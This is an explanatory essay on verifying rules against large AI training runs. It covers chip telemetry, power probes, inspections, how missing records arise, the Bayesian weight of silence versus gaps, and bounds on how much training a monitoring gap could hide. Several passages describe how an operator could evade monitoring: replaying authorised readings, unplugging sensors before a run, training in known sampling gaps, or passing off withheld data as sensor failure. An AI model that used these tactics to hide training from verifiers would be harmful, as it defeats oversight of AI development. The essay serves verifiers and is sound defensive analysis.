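# Missing Data and Monitoring Coverage in the Verification of AI Training Compute

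## What compute monitoring records and how data go missing

Compute verification means using records of what AI chips did to check whether someone followed a rule about training AI models ("compute" means processing power). Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in buildings with a heavy electricity supply. This physical scale is why so many proposals for regulating AI focus on monitoring chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, and anyone with the right records can count it.

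Verifying compliance with a rule against training means establishing from incomplete records that no training happened. The records are incomplete because sensors break, companies withhold files, and many chips have never had a monitoring device. An empty row in a database can therefore mean either that the chips were idle or that nobody was monitoring them.

### The parties and the rule

Two roles recur in this literature. The operator, usually called the "Prover" in technical papers, is the company or state whose chips are under scrutiny and who claims to have followed the rule. The verifier checks that claim, and may be a government supervising firms at home or a foreign or international body supervising a state. Shavit (2023) worked out this setting for AI chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* and modelled the operator as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from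 breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. That seems a fair description of a large firm or a state, and it matters for missing data because such an operator would much rather leave a gap in the record than an incriminating entry.

The running example is the claim "no training run above 10^26 FLOP took place at this operator's sites this year". A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic on a chip, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes.

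The figure of 10^26 comes from US policy. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. It also called for owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power, according to a DatacenterDynamics article that week. The White House rescinded the order in January 2025, but the same figure appears in California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

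The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The law still presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds that amount, according to the text of 27 July 2026 on the *Article 51* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and the Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls it an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

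Neither law forbids a run of any size. Crossing the threshold triggers duties such as risk assessment and disclosure, so the running example uses the laws' threshold for a stricter rule. Unlike the running example, both laws also add up a model's training compute over its whole history, and the Californian text includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A verifier who looked only for single large runs within one calendar year could miss a model that passed 10^26 in stages.

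No international regime of this kind is in force in late 2026. In April, Ansari found that the international proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation, and that the existing domestic thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. In August, War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* still treated a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs as hypothetical. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey post of 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) disclaimed expertise but judged the technical tools unready for deployment.

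### How training differs from inference

Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, passes data through the network once, from input to output. This is called a forward pass. Training starts with the same forward pass and adds two stages. In the backward pass, the chips compute how each of the model's parameters contributed to the error, and in the optimizer update, they change the parameters accordingly. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), a backward pass takes about twice the FLOP of a forward pass, so a training step takes about three times the arithmetic of inference on the same data, not counting the optimizer update.

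The update is the clearest sign of training visible from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attribute this to memory. The update is probably limited more by moving data than by calculation, so power draw falls briefly. Training across many chips also produces heavy traffic between them, because they must share their gradients, the corrections from the backward pass. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose grouping chips (128 in their example) behind an external connection with enough bandwidth for the text that inference sends but too little for gradients.

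The verifier infers training from a pattern in these measurements over seconds or minutes, because none of them records it directly. A damaged record can preserve a chip's average power draw but lose that pattern.

### What each kind of monitoring records

Chip counters are the easiest source of monitoring data to collect. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, come with a management library, NVML, which reports on the chip's physical state. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from it once a second: processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the host computer. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chip, and they do not expose the model's weights or training data. However, software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could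 switch the readings off or substitute others. Rahman and Tajdari therefore have to assume extra hardware that prevents this. Shavit proposes firmware on the chip that occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory for an inspector to examine later.

Network taps sit on the connections between chips and copy the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published through the research institute RAND, describes taps as a way to look for discrepancies between that traffic and the work an operator has declared. Since the traffic can include code as well as data, a tap could in principle show that a cluster ran the claimed workload and no other. But suitable devices still need research, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

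Power sensors range from the electricity meter of a whole building to a probe on a single cable. The building's meter already exists but gives only a coarse picture. Ansari cites about 3,600 kWh a day for the training of BLOOM, an open language model, but adds that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp got finer detail by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a current, around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampling it ten million times a second. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours with the same kind of coil and used the recordings of permitted, declared work as the standard for judging everything else. Kimpson warns that with this method, incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine verification even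 when the sensor on the suspect chip works perfectly.

Inspections record where chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors visiting a data center, counting the chips and installing security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Governments could start these inspections immediately if they had access to the sites. But a correct count is very little evidence of how the chips are used, because a hall of 10,000 chips has the same count whether the chips spent the year training or idle.

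Satellite images record buildings, construction and supporting infrastructure, and infrared images also record waste heat. These images can point to an undeclared data center, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Baker and colleagues class them as a less robust supplement to other methods. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that searching for secret sites will work well, partly because distributed training lets many scattered data centers work together on the same training run. They prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make them.

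### Declared uses, undeclared uses and unknown sites

Which of these instruments matters depends on where an operator might hide a violation. Baker and colleagues divide the problem by what the operator has declared, or reported about itself, ideally through technology that protects trade secrets. In the running case, this division gives three places to look.

The first is the declared work. If the operator reports a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the verifier must establish that the run took place as described and that its properties, here its size, satisfy the rule. Declarations need a format, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database that accounts for all of a company's compute in GPU-hours, with an entry for each workload.

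An operator could also put a known data center to undeclared use, for example by reporting its customer-facing inference honestly but leaving out a training run on the same machines. The usual answer is compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the available chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour), subtracts those that verified work explains, and checks whether enough remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this a "non-trivial argument" for most methods of classifying chip activity. Working out how large a run the remaining chip-hours could support is a separate calculation.

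Finally, there are data centers and scattered collections of chips that the verifier does not know about. Counters, taps and power probes are useless there because nobody has installed them. The verifier in the running case cannot ignore these locations, since "this operator's sites" includes any that the operator never mentioned.

Baker and colleagues argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Excellent sensors in declared data centers would add little if a hidden one were easy to run. They concede that this heuristic ignores an operator who spreads a violation over several routes, and suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each part. In the running example, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP in known data centers and the same outside them.

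### Five kinds of "nothing"

Five quite different situations can leave a database with no activity to show.

The innocent case is an observed zero, where a working sensor monitored a chip that did no work. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to changes in current, so a flat line from it does not by itself mean that no current flowed. They recorded an idle GPU as a baseline, and a verifier needs a similar comparison before calling a quiet signal a zero.

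Data may also be missing because a sensor failed. The record would be blank whether the chip was idle, serving customers or training. If failures are random, the lost hours probably resemble the hours around them, and the verifier can make a reasonable estimate. This method fails under informative missingness, where whether data are missing depends on what they would have shown. That can happen without any deception, for example if a sensor overheats only when the chips work hardest.

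Operators can also withhold records, which leaves a gap in the data, or alter them, which may leave no gap. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls the software could report values without measuring them, or replay readings from authorised work while something else runs. A false zero reported this way looks the same in the database as an observed one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and presume that it conceals a violation. This presumption is fair only where the verifier can tell refusal from breakdown, and operators who want to cheat have good reason to make refusals look like breakdowns. How much the verifier should update on missing data depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the data would be missing if training took place, divided by the probability that they would be missing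 if it did not.

If a chip never had a sensor, the verifier knows only that the chip exists and could have been running. When a sensor fails, by contrast, the verifier can extrapolate from earlier readings of the same machine.

The database has no row for a site that nobody knows about, so the total is the same as if the site had been entered as zero.

Suppose four groups of 1,000 chips show no activity for a 30-day month, the verifier doesn't know about a fifth site, and all five are counted as 0. Each group of 1,000 chips had 720,000 chip-hours available.

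| Reason for the empty record | Database entry (chip-hours used) | What the verifier can support |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed zero | 0 | 0 |
| Failed sensor | 0 | 0 to 720,000 |
| Record withheld or altered | 0 | 0 to 720,000 |
| No sensor ever fitted | 0 | 0 to 720,000 |
| Unknown site | 0 | 0 to an unknown amount |
| Total | 0 | 0 to 2,160,000, plus the unknown site |

The database total for the month is zero chip-hours, which may be correct, but only one of the five rows supports it. Chip-hours used cannot be negative, so a wrong zero can only make the total too low, and collecting more records with the same fault will not average the error out. This is especially harmful in compute accounting, because hours wrongly counted as idle are left out of the remainder that should concern the verifier.

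### Four dimensions of coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant chips, hours and signals for which the verifier holds trustworthy readings. The share of chips with a sensor, which operators and regulators may be tempted to quote as coverage, leaves out hours, signals and whether the readings can be trusted.

Monitoring can also have gaps in time. A sensor that works for eleven months of the year leaves one month unrecorded. Short samples can also fall between optimizer updates. Gargiulo and Kulp used five-second recordings and made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a verifier who took five-second samples at arbitrary times would have no such assurance.

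The signal also has to suit what the verifier wants to know. Counters offer nine slow measurements, and the coil offers a single fast one. In the running case, the verifier needs to know whether a chip was training and how much training it did. Gargiulo and Kulp built their classifier on features that do not depend on the absolute strength of the signal. This is sensible for recognising training, but the amount of training in FLOP has to be measured another way.

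Trustworthiness is the hardest dimension to quantify. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs expose little telemetry (automatic measurements from the chip) that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualise the chips. A second instrument helps check the chip's measurements. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, compared the chip's reported power draw with an external smart plug's readings for 49 workloads on a desktop machine. But an external probe also needs protection. Gargiulo and Kulp say theirs would require tamper-resistant mechanisms and probably a continuous presence on site.

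Small gaps in monitoring combine into a larger one. If 95% of an operator's chips have sensors, those sensors deliver readings for 95% of the hours, and 90% of the readings travel by a route the operator cannot alter, then the verifier has trustworthy readings for about 81% of chip-hours (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). This assumes that the sensors measure the right signal.

A coverage figure depends on a list of chips, and that list may be incomplete. Shavit observed in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to refit some of them or even find them. He concluded that these unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs his system could reliably detect. A verifier could monitor every chip on its list without lowering that minimum.

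## When silence counts as evidence: the probability argument

Silence here means that the monitoring could have raised an alarm but did not, as when every chip an operator owns has a working sensor and a full year of trustworthy readings raises no alarm. During a gap, the verifier has no trustworthy reading, so no alarm was possible. In probability theory, the weight of silence as evidence and the weight of a gap depend on different numbers.

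### The weight of silence

Let T stand for "forbidden training took place". The verifier starts with some probability that T is true, called the prior. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after an observation. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that T is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation if T) / P(observation if not T)

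The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers suspicion, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

If training took place, monitoring raises an alarm with the detection probability d and misses it with probability 1 − d. If no training took place, monitoring raises a false alarm with probability f and no alarm with probability 1 − f. So:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

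Suppose the prior is 20%, which gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the false-alarm rate is 3%, roughly what Rahman and Tajdari measured for their telemetry classifier. If the detection probability is 0.9, silence multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.97, or about 0.10. The odds fall to about 0.026 and the probability to about 2.5%. If the detection probability is 0.3, silence multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.97, or about 0.72, and the probability falls only to about 15%.

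Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine 1,000 such operators, 200 of whom trained and 800 of whom did not. If the detection probability is 0.9, monitoring misses 20 of the 200 who trained and raises no alarm for 776 of the 800 who did not. Training therefore took place in 20 of the 796 silent cases (2.5%). If the detection probability is 0.3, monitoring misses 140 of the 200, and training took place in 140 of the 916 silent cases (15.3%).

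The false-alarm rate affects the strength of silence as evidence much less than the detection probability does. Suppose the verifier makes the alarm more sensitive, so that detection rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and false alarms rise from 3% to 10%. Silence now lowers the probability from 20% to about 1.4%. But an alarm becomes weaker evidence, raising the probability from 20% to about 70% instead of 88%. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to prefer this kind of trade-off, and their classifier allows it without retraining.

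The detection probability has to account for every place the claim covers, including places with no sensors. If sensors catch 90% of the training that runs on monitored chips, but a violator would use those chips only half of the time, the detection probability is 0.45, and silence lowers a 20% probability of a violation only to about 12%. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, concludes that verifiers cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (capacity counted in Nvidia H100 chips) if their owners actively conceal them. If an operator would put a forbidden run in such a facility, silence from its declared data centers has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

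The verifier also cannot simply multiply the ratios from repeated checks. Twelve monthly checks that found nothing, each with a detection probability of 0.3, would lower the probability of a year-long run from 20% to about 0.5% if each had an independent chance of catching it. But a disguise that defeats the January check may defeat the other eleven too. If it does, and false alarms also recur every month, the twelve checks provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability stays at about 15%.

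### The weight of a gap

For a gap, the verifier needs the ratio already introduced for missing data:

likelihood ratio of a gap = P(gap if T) / P(gap if not T)

The ratio for a gap does not depend on the detection probability or the false-alarm rate. If records go missing 5% of the time whether or not training took place, the ratio is 1 and the verifier's estimate of the probability of training should stay at 20%. If the probability of a gap is 0.20 with training and 0.02 without, the ratio is 10 and the estimate should rise to about 71%. An alarm from the weaker monitor described above has the same ratio (0.30 / 0.03), so this gap is equally strong evidence of training.

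The ratio can also fall below 1. A chip on a repair bench cannot train, so a gap that an outside technician confirms was caused by a repair should lower suspicion a little. Outside confirmation is essential because an operator who knew that repairs lowered suspicion would have a reason to invent them.

The table uses the same 1,000 operators, with gap probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02. When the record is complete, the detection probability is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 3%.

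| Outcome | Trained (of 200) | Did not train (of 800) | Probability of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 144 | 24 | 86% |
| Complete record, no alarm | 16 | 760 | 2% |
| Gap | 40 | 16 | 71% |

A database that stores gaps as zeros merges the last two rows. It then shows 832 operators without an alarm, of whom 6.7% trained. That is about three times the rate for operators with complete records and less than a tenth of the rate for operators with gaps.

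The gap probabilities in this example are invented, but they have been measured in air pollution monitoring. US states run the monitors that decide whether their own counties meet federal standards, and a monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied one monitor in Jersey City across 21 local pollution alerts. It delivered 88% of its scheduled daily readings on average, but 28 percentage points fewer on alert days. A reading was therefore missing about 40% of the time on alert days against 12% on average, a ratio of roughly 3.3. The ratio is imprecise because there were only 21 alerts and an alert is only a forecast of pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou also applied the method to 1,359 monitors and found clusters of similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

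If readings go missing more often when the air is bad, a missing reading is evidence of bad air, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. That may explain the agencies' motive, but it doesn't change the ratio.

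The weight of a gap as evidence can depend on its cause, though. Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System, and the signal can drop out because crowded waters saturate the system, equipment works badly, or crews switch the transmitter off (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*). Most dropouts seem to be innocent. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11 to 16% of unseen fishing activity to intentional disabling and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. But Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, found that intentional disabling clusters near the waters of Argentina and West Africa and in the Northwest Pacific, where illegal fishing is a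 concern. One average ratio for every gap at sea would be too low in those regions and too high elsewhere. Similarly, a verifier of chips should assign a ratio near 1 to a gap that affects every customer of a data center during a power cut, and a higher ratio to a gap that begins just as a large job starts.

A gap is also more suspicious when the operator could not easily have lied instead. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, model a source who wants others to believe something the source knows is false. The source lies if the penalty for lying is low and says nothing if it is high. In their main experiment, 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about a tax reform. Readers inferred that the answer was the unwelcome one, and did so more strongly when the politician was a finance minister than when the politician was a junior member who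 might not know. The experiment is evidence about how people reason, but the model's logic also applies to operators. An operator who can fake an idle reading has no need to leave a gap. Once tamper-resistant sensors make faking hard, withholding data is the main option left, so the remaining gaps are more suspicious.

### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Donald Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing and analyse only what is left. He used the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random". Statisticians now usually distinguish three kinds of missing data, according to what the chance of losing a reading depends on.

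Readings are missing completely at random if the chance that a reading is missing doesn't depend on what the chips were doing or on anything else in the data. For example, if a logging server drops one reading in a hundred purely by chance, the other 99% are a fair sample of the whole.

Data can be "missing at random", despite the name, when the chance of losing a reading depends on other things the verifier has recorded. Once the verifier accounts for those things, the chance of loss must not depend on the missing values themselves. Suppose two halls have the same number of chips, and the chance of losing a reading depends only on which hall it comes from. Hall A loses 10% of its readings, and hall B, which has a bad network link, loses 50%. The chips in A are busy 80% of the time and those in B 20%, so the true average is 50%. The surviving readings average about 59% because more of them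 come from hall A. The verifier can recover the 50% by averaging each hall separately and then averaging the two results.

Readings are missing not at random, the informative missingness described earlier, if their chance of being lost depends on their values even after the verifier has accounted for everything on record. Examples include the overheating sensor and an operator who unplugs a sensor before starting a forbidden run. For Bayesian analysis, Rubin also required that the parameters of the missing-data process be "distinct" from those under study, which means roughly that knowing one would not help in guessing the other. An operator who decides both when to train and when to disconnect the sensors breaks that condition too. The verifier cannot tell from the surviving readings alone whether the lost ones were missing at random, because testing that would require the lost readings.

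Chip telemetry often fails these conditions even when nobody is hiding anything. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, argue that missing GPU data do not fit the usual missing-at-random assumptions, since gaps can come from driver resets, faults in the exporting software or chips that lose their connection to the host computer. They analysed five such disconnections at a computing center in Göttingen. Temperature and power could look normal until the failure, when some or all of the chip's readings disappeared. The sample is small, and they dated each failure by the drop in monitoring data, which partly explains why the two coincide. They also report that instability is a particular problem under sustained high load. Training is such a load, so ordinary hardware faults alone could push the ratio of a gap above 1.

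Even when the calendar alone decides which readings are missing, the gaps can bias the record if the people being monitored know the schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US air monitors that ran once every six days on a known schedule. Satellite data showed significantly worse air on the unmonitored days, and Zou traced the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days. An operator who knew a verifier's sampling schedule could similarly train during the gaps, which is a good reason to make checks unpredictable.

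### Why averages cannot fill a strategic gap

The usual remedy for missing data is imputation, which replaces each missing value with an estimate. The GPU failure-prediction system in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) fills missing minutes by linear interpolation, drawing a straight line from the last reading before a gap to the first one after it. It also records which values were missing and how many. This approach seems sensible when the aim is to spot a failing chip rather than to catch an owner who is hiding something.

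Linear interpolation would let a cheating operator hide training. The operator could disconnect the sensor while the chips are idle, train, and reconnect it once the chips are idle again. Interpolation would then fill the whole gap with idle readings.

Averages over a longer period fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 chips are busy 30% of the time in the 620 hours of a month that the verifier can see, and 95% of the time in the 100 hours that the operator hides. Filling the gap with the visible average gives 30,000 busy chip-hours, when the true figure is 95,000. The imputed values also come from hours without training, so they contain none of the patterns that a training detector is designed to find. After imputation, the gap looks like monitored hours in which nothing was detected, and the verifier may apply a detection probability of 0.9 to readings that were never taken.

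Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, so the spread between them reflects some of the uncertainty. In the standard form, those values are still based on the recorded hours. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) cite a review which found that very few papers using multiple imputation gave full details of their approach and assumptions.

Estimates are safer when they come from data that the operator cannot influence. Mu and colleagues filled gaps in fine-particle data using readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving more weight to the nearer ones. This method explained 81.4% of the variation in the readings they did have, but could fill only 38.6% of the missing ones. A second method, based partly on satellite observations, filled them all. Both methods gave the missing days a longer tail of high pollution than the recorded days at the suspicious monitors,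 but not at the others. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent would be an electricity supplier's own meter rather than neighbouring chips, which the same operator controls.

The verifier can also adopt a rule under which an operator never gains by withholding data. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem through US college admissions, where applicants can take both the SAT and the ACT and report only the better score. The college cannot tell an applicant who hid a bad score from one who took a single test. If everyone took both tests, it could reject anyone who reported only one, but in practice this would also reject honest applicants who took only one. Ordinary sensor failures create the same problem for the verifier, because a dishonest operator can pass off withheld data as a failure.

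Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a decision rule "truthful" if leaving out information can never improve the result. In their example, the best such rule turns away applicants who report only a high ACT score, because accepting them would also let in people who had hidden a low SAT score. For chips, a truthful rule would give credit only for readings that show innocent use, and none for gaps. Honest operators with broken sensors would then lose credit because dishonest ones hide readings, and the parties to an agreement have to decide whether to accept that.

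### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The best-known statistical case for this slogan comes from medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had only failed to find a statistically significant difference between treatments. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although its investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. With 100, they had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about, but they still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

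By the usual convention, a trial finds a "significant" difference about 5% of the time when none exists. That trial's chance of detecting a worthwhile difference was also 5%, so the formula for silence gives its null result a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.95, which is 1. The result was therefore almost no evidence about whether a worthwhile difference existed.

Altman and Bland give another example, a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase. Only five trials found a significant effect on deaths, but the pooled results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Reducing each trial to "significant" or "not significant" had discarded weak evidence that added up. A verifier who keeps only a log of alarms risks the same loss, because several readings just below the alarm threshold may together be stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

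Read literally, however, the slogan is false. The prior is the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the first example, an alarm has a probability of 20.4% and would raise the verifier's prior of 20% to 88%, while silence has a probability of 79.6% and would lower it to 2.5%. The weighted average of 88% and 2.5% is 20%, the same as the prior. So if an alarm would raise suspicion, silence must lower it, even if only slightly.

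Philosophers have argued over the same point using fossils. A fossil midway between two living species would support the view that they share an ancestor. Suppose searchers had a 1% chance of finding such a fossil if the species did share an ancestor, and no chance if they didn't. Failing to find one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which is evidence against a shared ancestor but far too weak to matter. Much of the dispute disappears once people separate whether an absence is evidence from how strong that evidence is.

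Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, apply this quantitative view to a much older supposed fallacy, which is to argue that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or the reverse. They hold that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. For example, "This drug is safe because no one has found side effects" is a poor argument after one careless test but a good one after fifty careful tests.

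Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, add the idea of epistemic closure, the extent to which a source would contain a fact if it were true. A railway timetable has high closure, so if Hatfield is not among the stops, the train does not stop there. They also describe a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If everyone has replied, Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied, the remark is not evidence either way. Between those extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of replies. Similarly, a run's absence from an operator's declared list is evidence that it did not happen only to the extent that a real run would have been listed. Runs at the unknown sites discussed in the previous section would not be listed, so their absence is not evidence that they did not happen.

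In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the probabilistic account, which he takes to mean that absence counts when people strongly expected to find evidence. He objects that scientists who study the deep past reason from absence even though they seldom expect to find much. On his "Pragmatic View", such arguments are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This seems to describe research correctly, and a verifier could well use silence that is only weak evidence to decide where to look next. But the likelihood ratio doesn't require a strong expectation of finding evidence. Even with a detection probability of 0.3, silence is slight evidence of absence, and its usefulness for research doesn't make that evidence stronger.

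Courts sometimes have to decide a case even when the evidence is too weak to settle it. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, distinguishes conclusions about what is plausibly true from legal presumptions about what a court should take as true. A treaty rule that presumed a violation whenever records were missing would be a legal presumption, so it would not change the probability that training had occurred.

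The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true where nobody has looked and nearly true where sensors are weak. It is false for complete records from good sensors, because finding no sign of training in them can be strong evidence that none took place. It can also mislead when records have gaps, because a gap may itself be evidence that training did take place. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" to ask first whether there is any information at all, and this advice applies in all of these cases.

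### Are the numbers guesswork?

One objection to this arithmetic is that its inputs are poorly known. No international agreement is in force yet, so nobody can count how often operators break one, and the 20% is not a measured frequency. The detection probability is only slightly better grounded, because tests can measure it against known disguises but a determined operator will look for a new one.

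The objection is valid against anyone who claims that the probability of training is 2.5%. It is weaker against the likelihood ratio, which the verifier can publish alone for readers to combine with their own priors. The verifier can also start from a target probability and calculate how good the monitoring would have to be to reach it. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 3%.

| Prior | After silence, d = 0.3 | After silence, d = 0.6 | After silence, d = 0.9 | d needed to reach 1% |
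|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | about 0.81 |
| 20% | 15% | 9.3% | 2.5% | about 0.96 |
| 50% | 42% | 29% | 9.3% | about 0.99 |

If two governments agree only that the prior is between 5% and 50% and the detection probability is between 0.6 and 0.9, they can conclude that the probability after silence is between 0.5% and 29%. That range is wide, and nobody should report only its midpoint. The governments can still use the last column to negotiate a detection probability. Even the more trusting government, with its 5% prior, needs a detection probability of about 0.81 to reach 1%, so neither should accept 0.6 for that standard.

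Some bounds on hidden computation need no prior probability that the operator tried to hide any. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, recommend reporting the range of effects that a null result leaves open. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, do something similar for chips by calculating the largest hidden computation that a record of power draw cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. For Nvidia A100 chips the worst-case figure is 1.16, more than the whole declared capacity, so power readings alone would exclude nothing useful. Under the most restrictive conditions they consider, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure falls to 0.059.

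P(gap if T) is harder to estimate for gaps because it depends on the strategy of an operator trying not to be predictable. But since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio of P(gap if T) to P(gap if not T) is at most 1 divided by P(gap if not T). If gaps occur in 2% of cases without training, the ratio is at most 50, and a gap can raise a 20% prior probability of training to at most about 93%. If they occur in 20% of such cases, the ratio is at most 5, and the same prior can rise to at most about 56%. The verifier can estimate the rate of gaps without training from the outage records of honest operators. More reliable sensors lower this rate, which leaves fewer gaps to explain and makes it harder for a dishonest operator to pass off deliberate gaps as ordinary outages.

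## How much training could fit inside a gap

A gap in monitoring can hide no more training than the affected chips could have done while unmonitored. The verifier can therefore calculate the largest possible hidden run without estimating how likely the operator was to attempt one.

### The largest hidden run

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

largest hidden run = unmonitored chip-hours × peak speed × highest plausible utilisation

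Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip could do in an hour if it never had to wait for data. Real workloads fall short of this peak, and utilisation is the share of it that they reach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives cloud companies a nearly identical formula, taken from Heim and colleagues, for calculating how much compute each customer has used. That formula uses the time the chips were active and allows a default figure for utilisation. For a worst case, the verifier instead needs the unmonitored hours and the highest utilisation the operator could have reached.

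Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the year's total is:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP

If the verifier has trustworthy readings for 99% of those chip-hours, the other 1% could hold about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, but enough to hide one of 10^25, the European threshold. A gap of about 8% could hold 10^26. These limits hold only if the sensors would have detected any training in the monitored hours.

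The 81% coverage calculated earlier from three modest shortfalls leaves room for about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than enough for two forbidden runs. The four groups of 1,000 chips with empty records seem much less worrying, because their 2,160,000 doubtful chip-hours could allow only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The amount of training possible at the fifth, unknown site still has no upper bound.

### What makes the bound wider

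The 40% utilisation in this example is a middling value. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches about 50%, and that utilisation across AI workloads runs from below 1% to around 90%. Shavit cautiously assumes 100%. A verifier who wants a worst-case bound needs a high utilisation figure, because a typical one gives only the size of a typical hidden run.

Peak speed also depends on the number format and the chip. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number, and the H100 figure above is for 16-bit arithmetic. If an operator could train with 8-bit numbers and that doubled the speed, the same gap would hold twice as many operations. Newer chips also fit more operations into a gap. In 2023, Shavit assumed chips three times as fast as the H100 when he estimated what inspectors would face after several more years of progress.

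| Assumption for 100,000 chips | FLOP a year | Largest run in a 1% gap | Gap that could hold 10^26 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Example as above | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.9% |
| Utilisation of 50% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3% |
| Lower precision doubles the speed | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4.0% |
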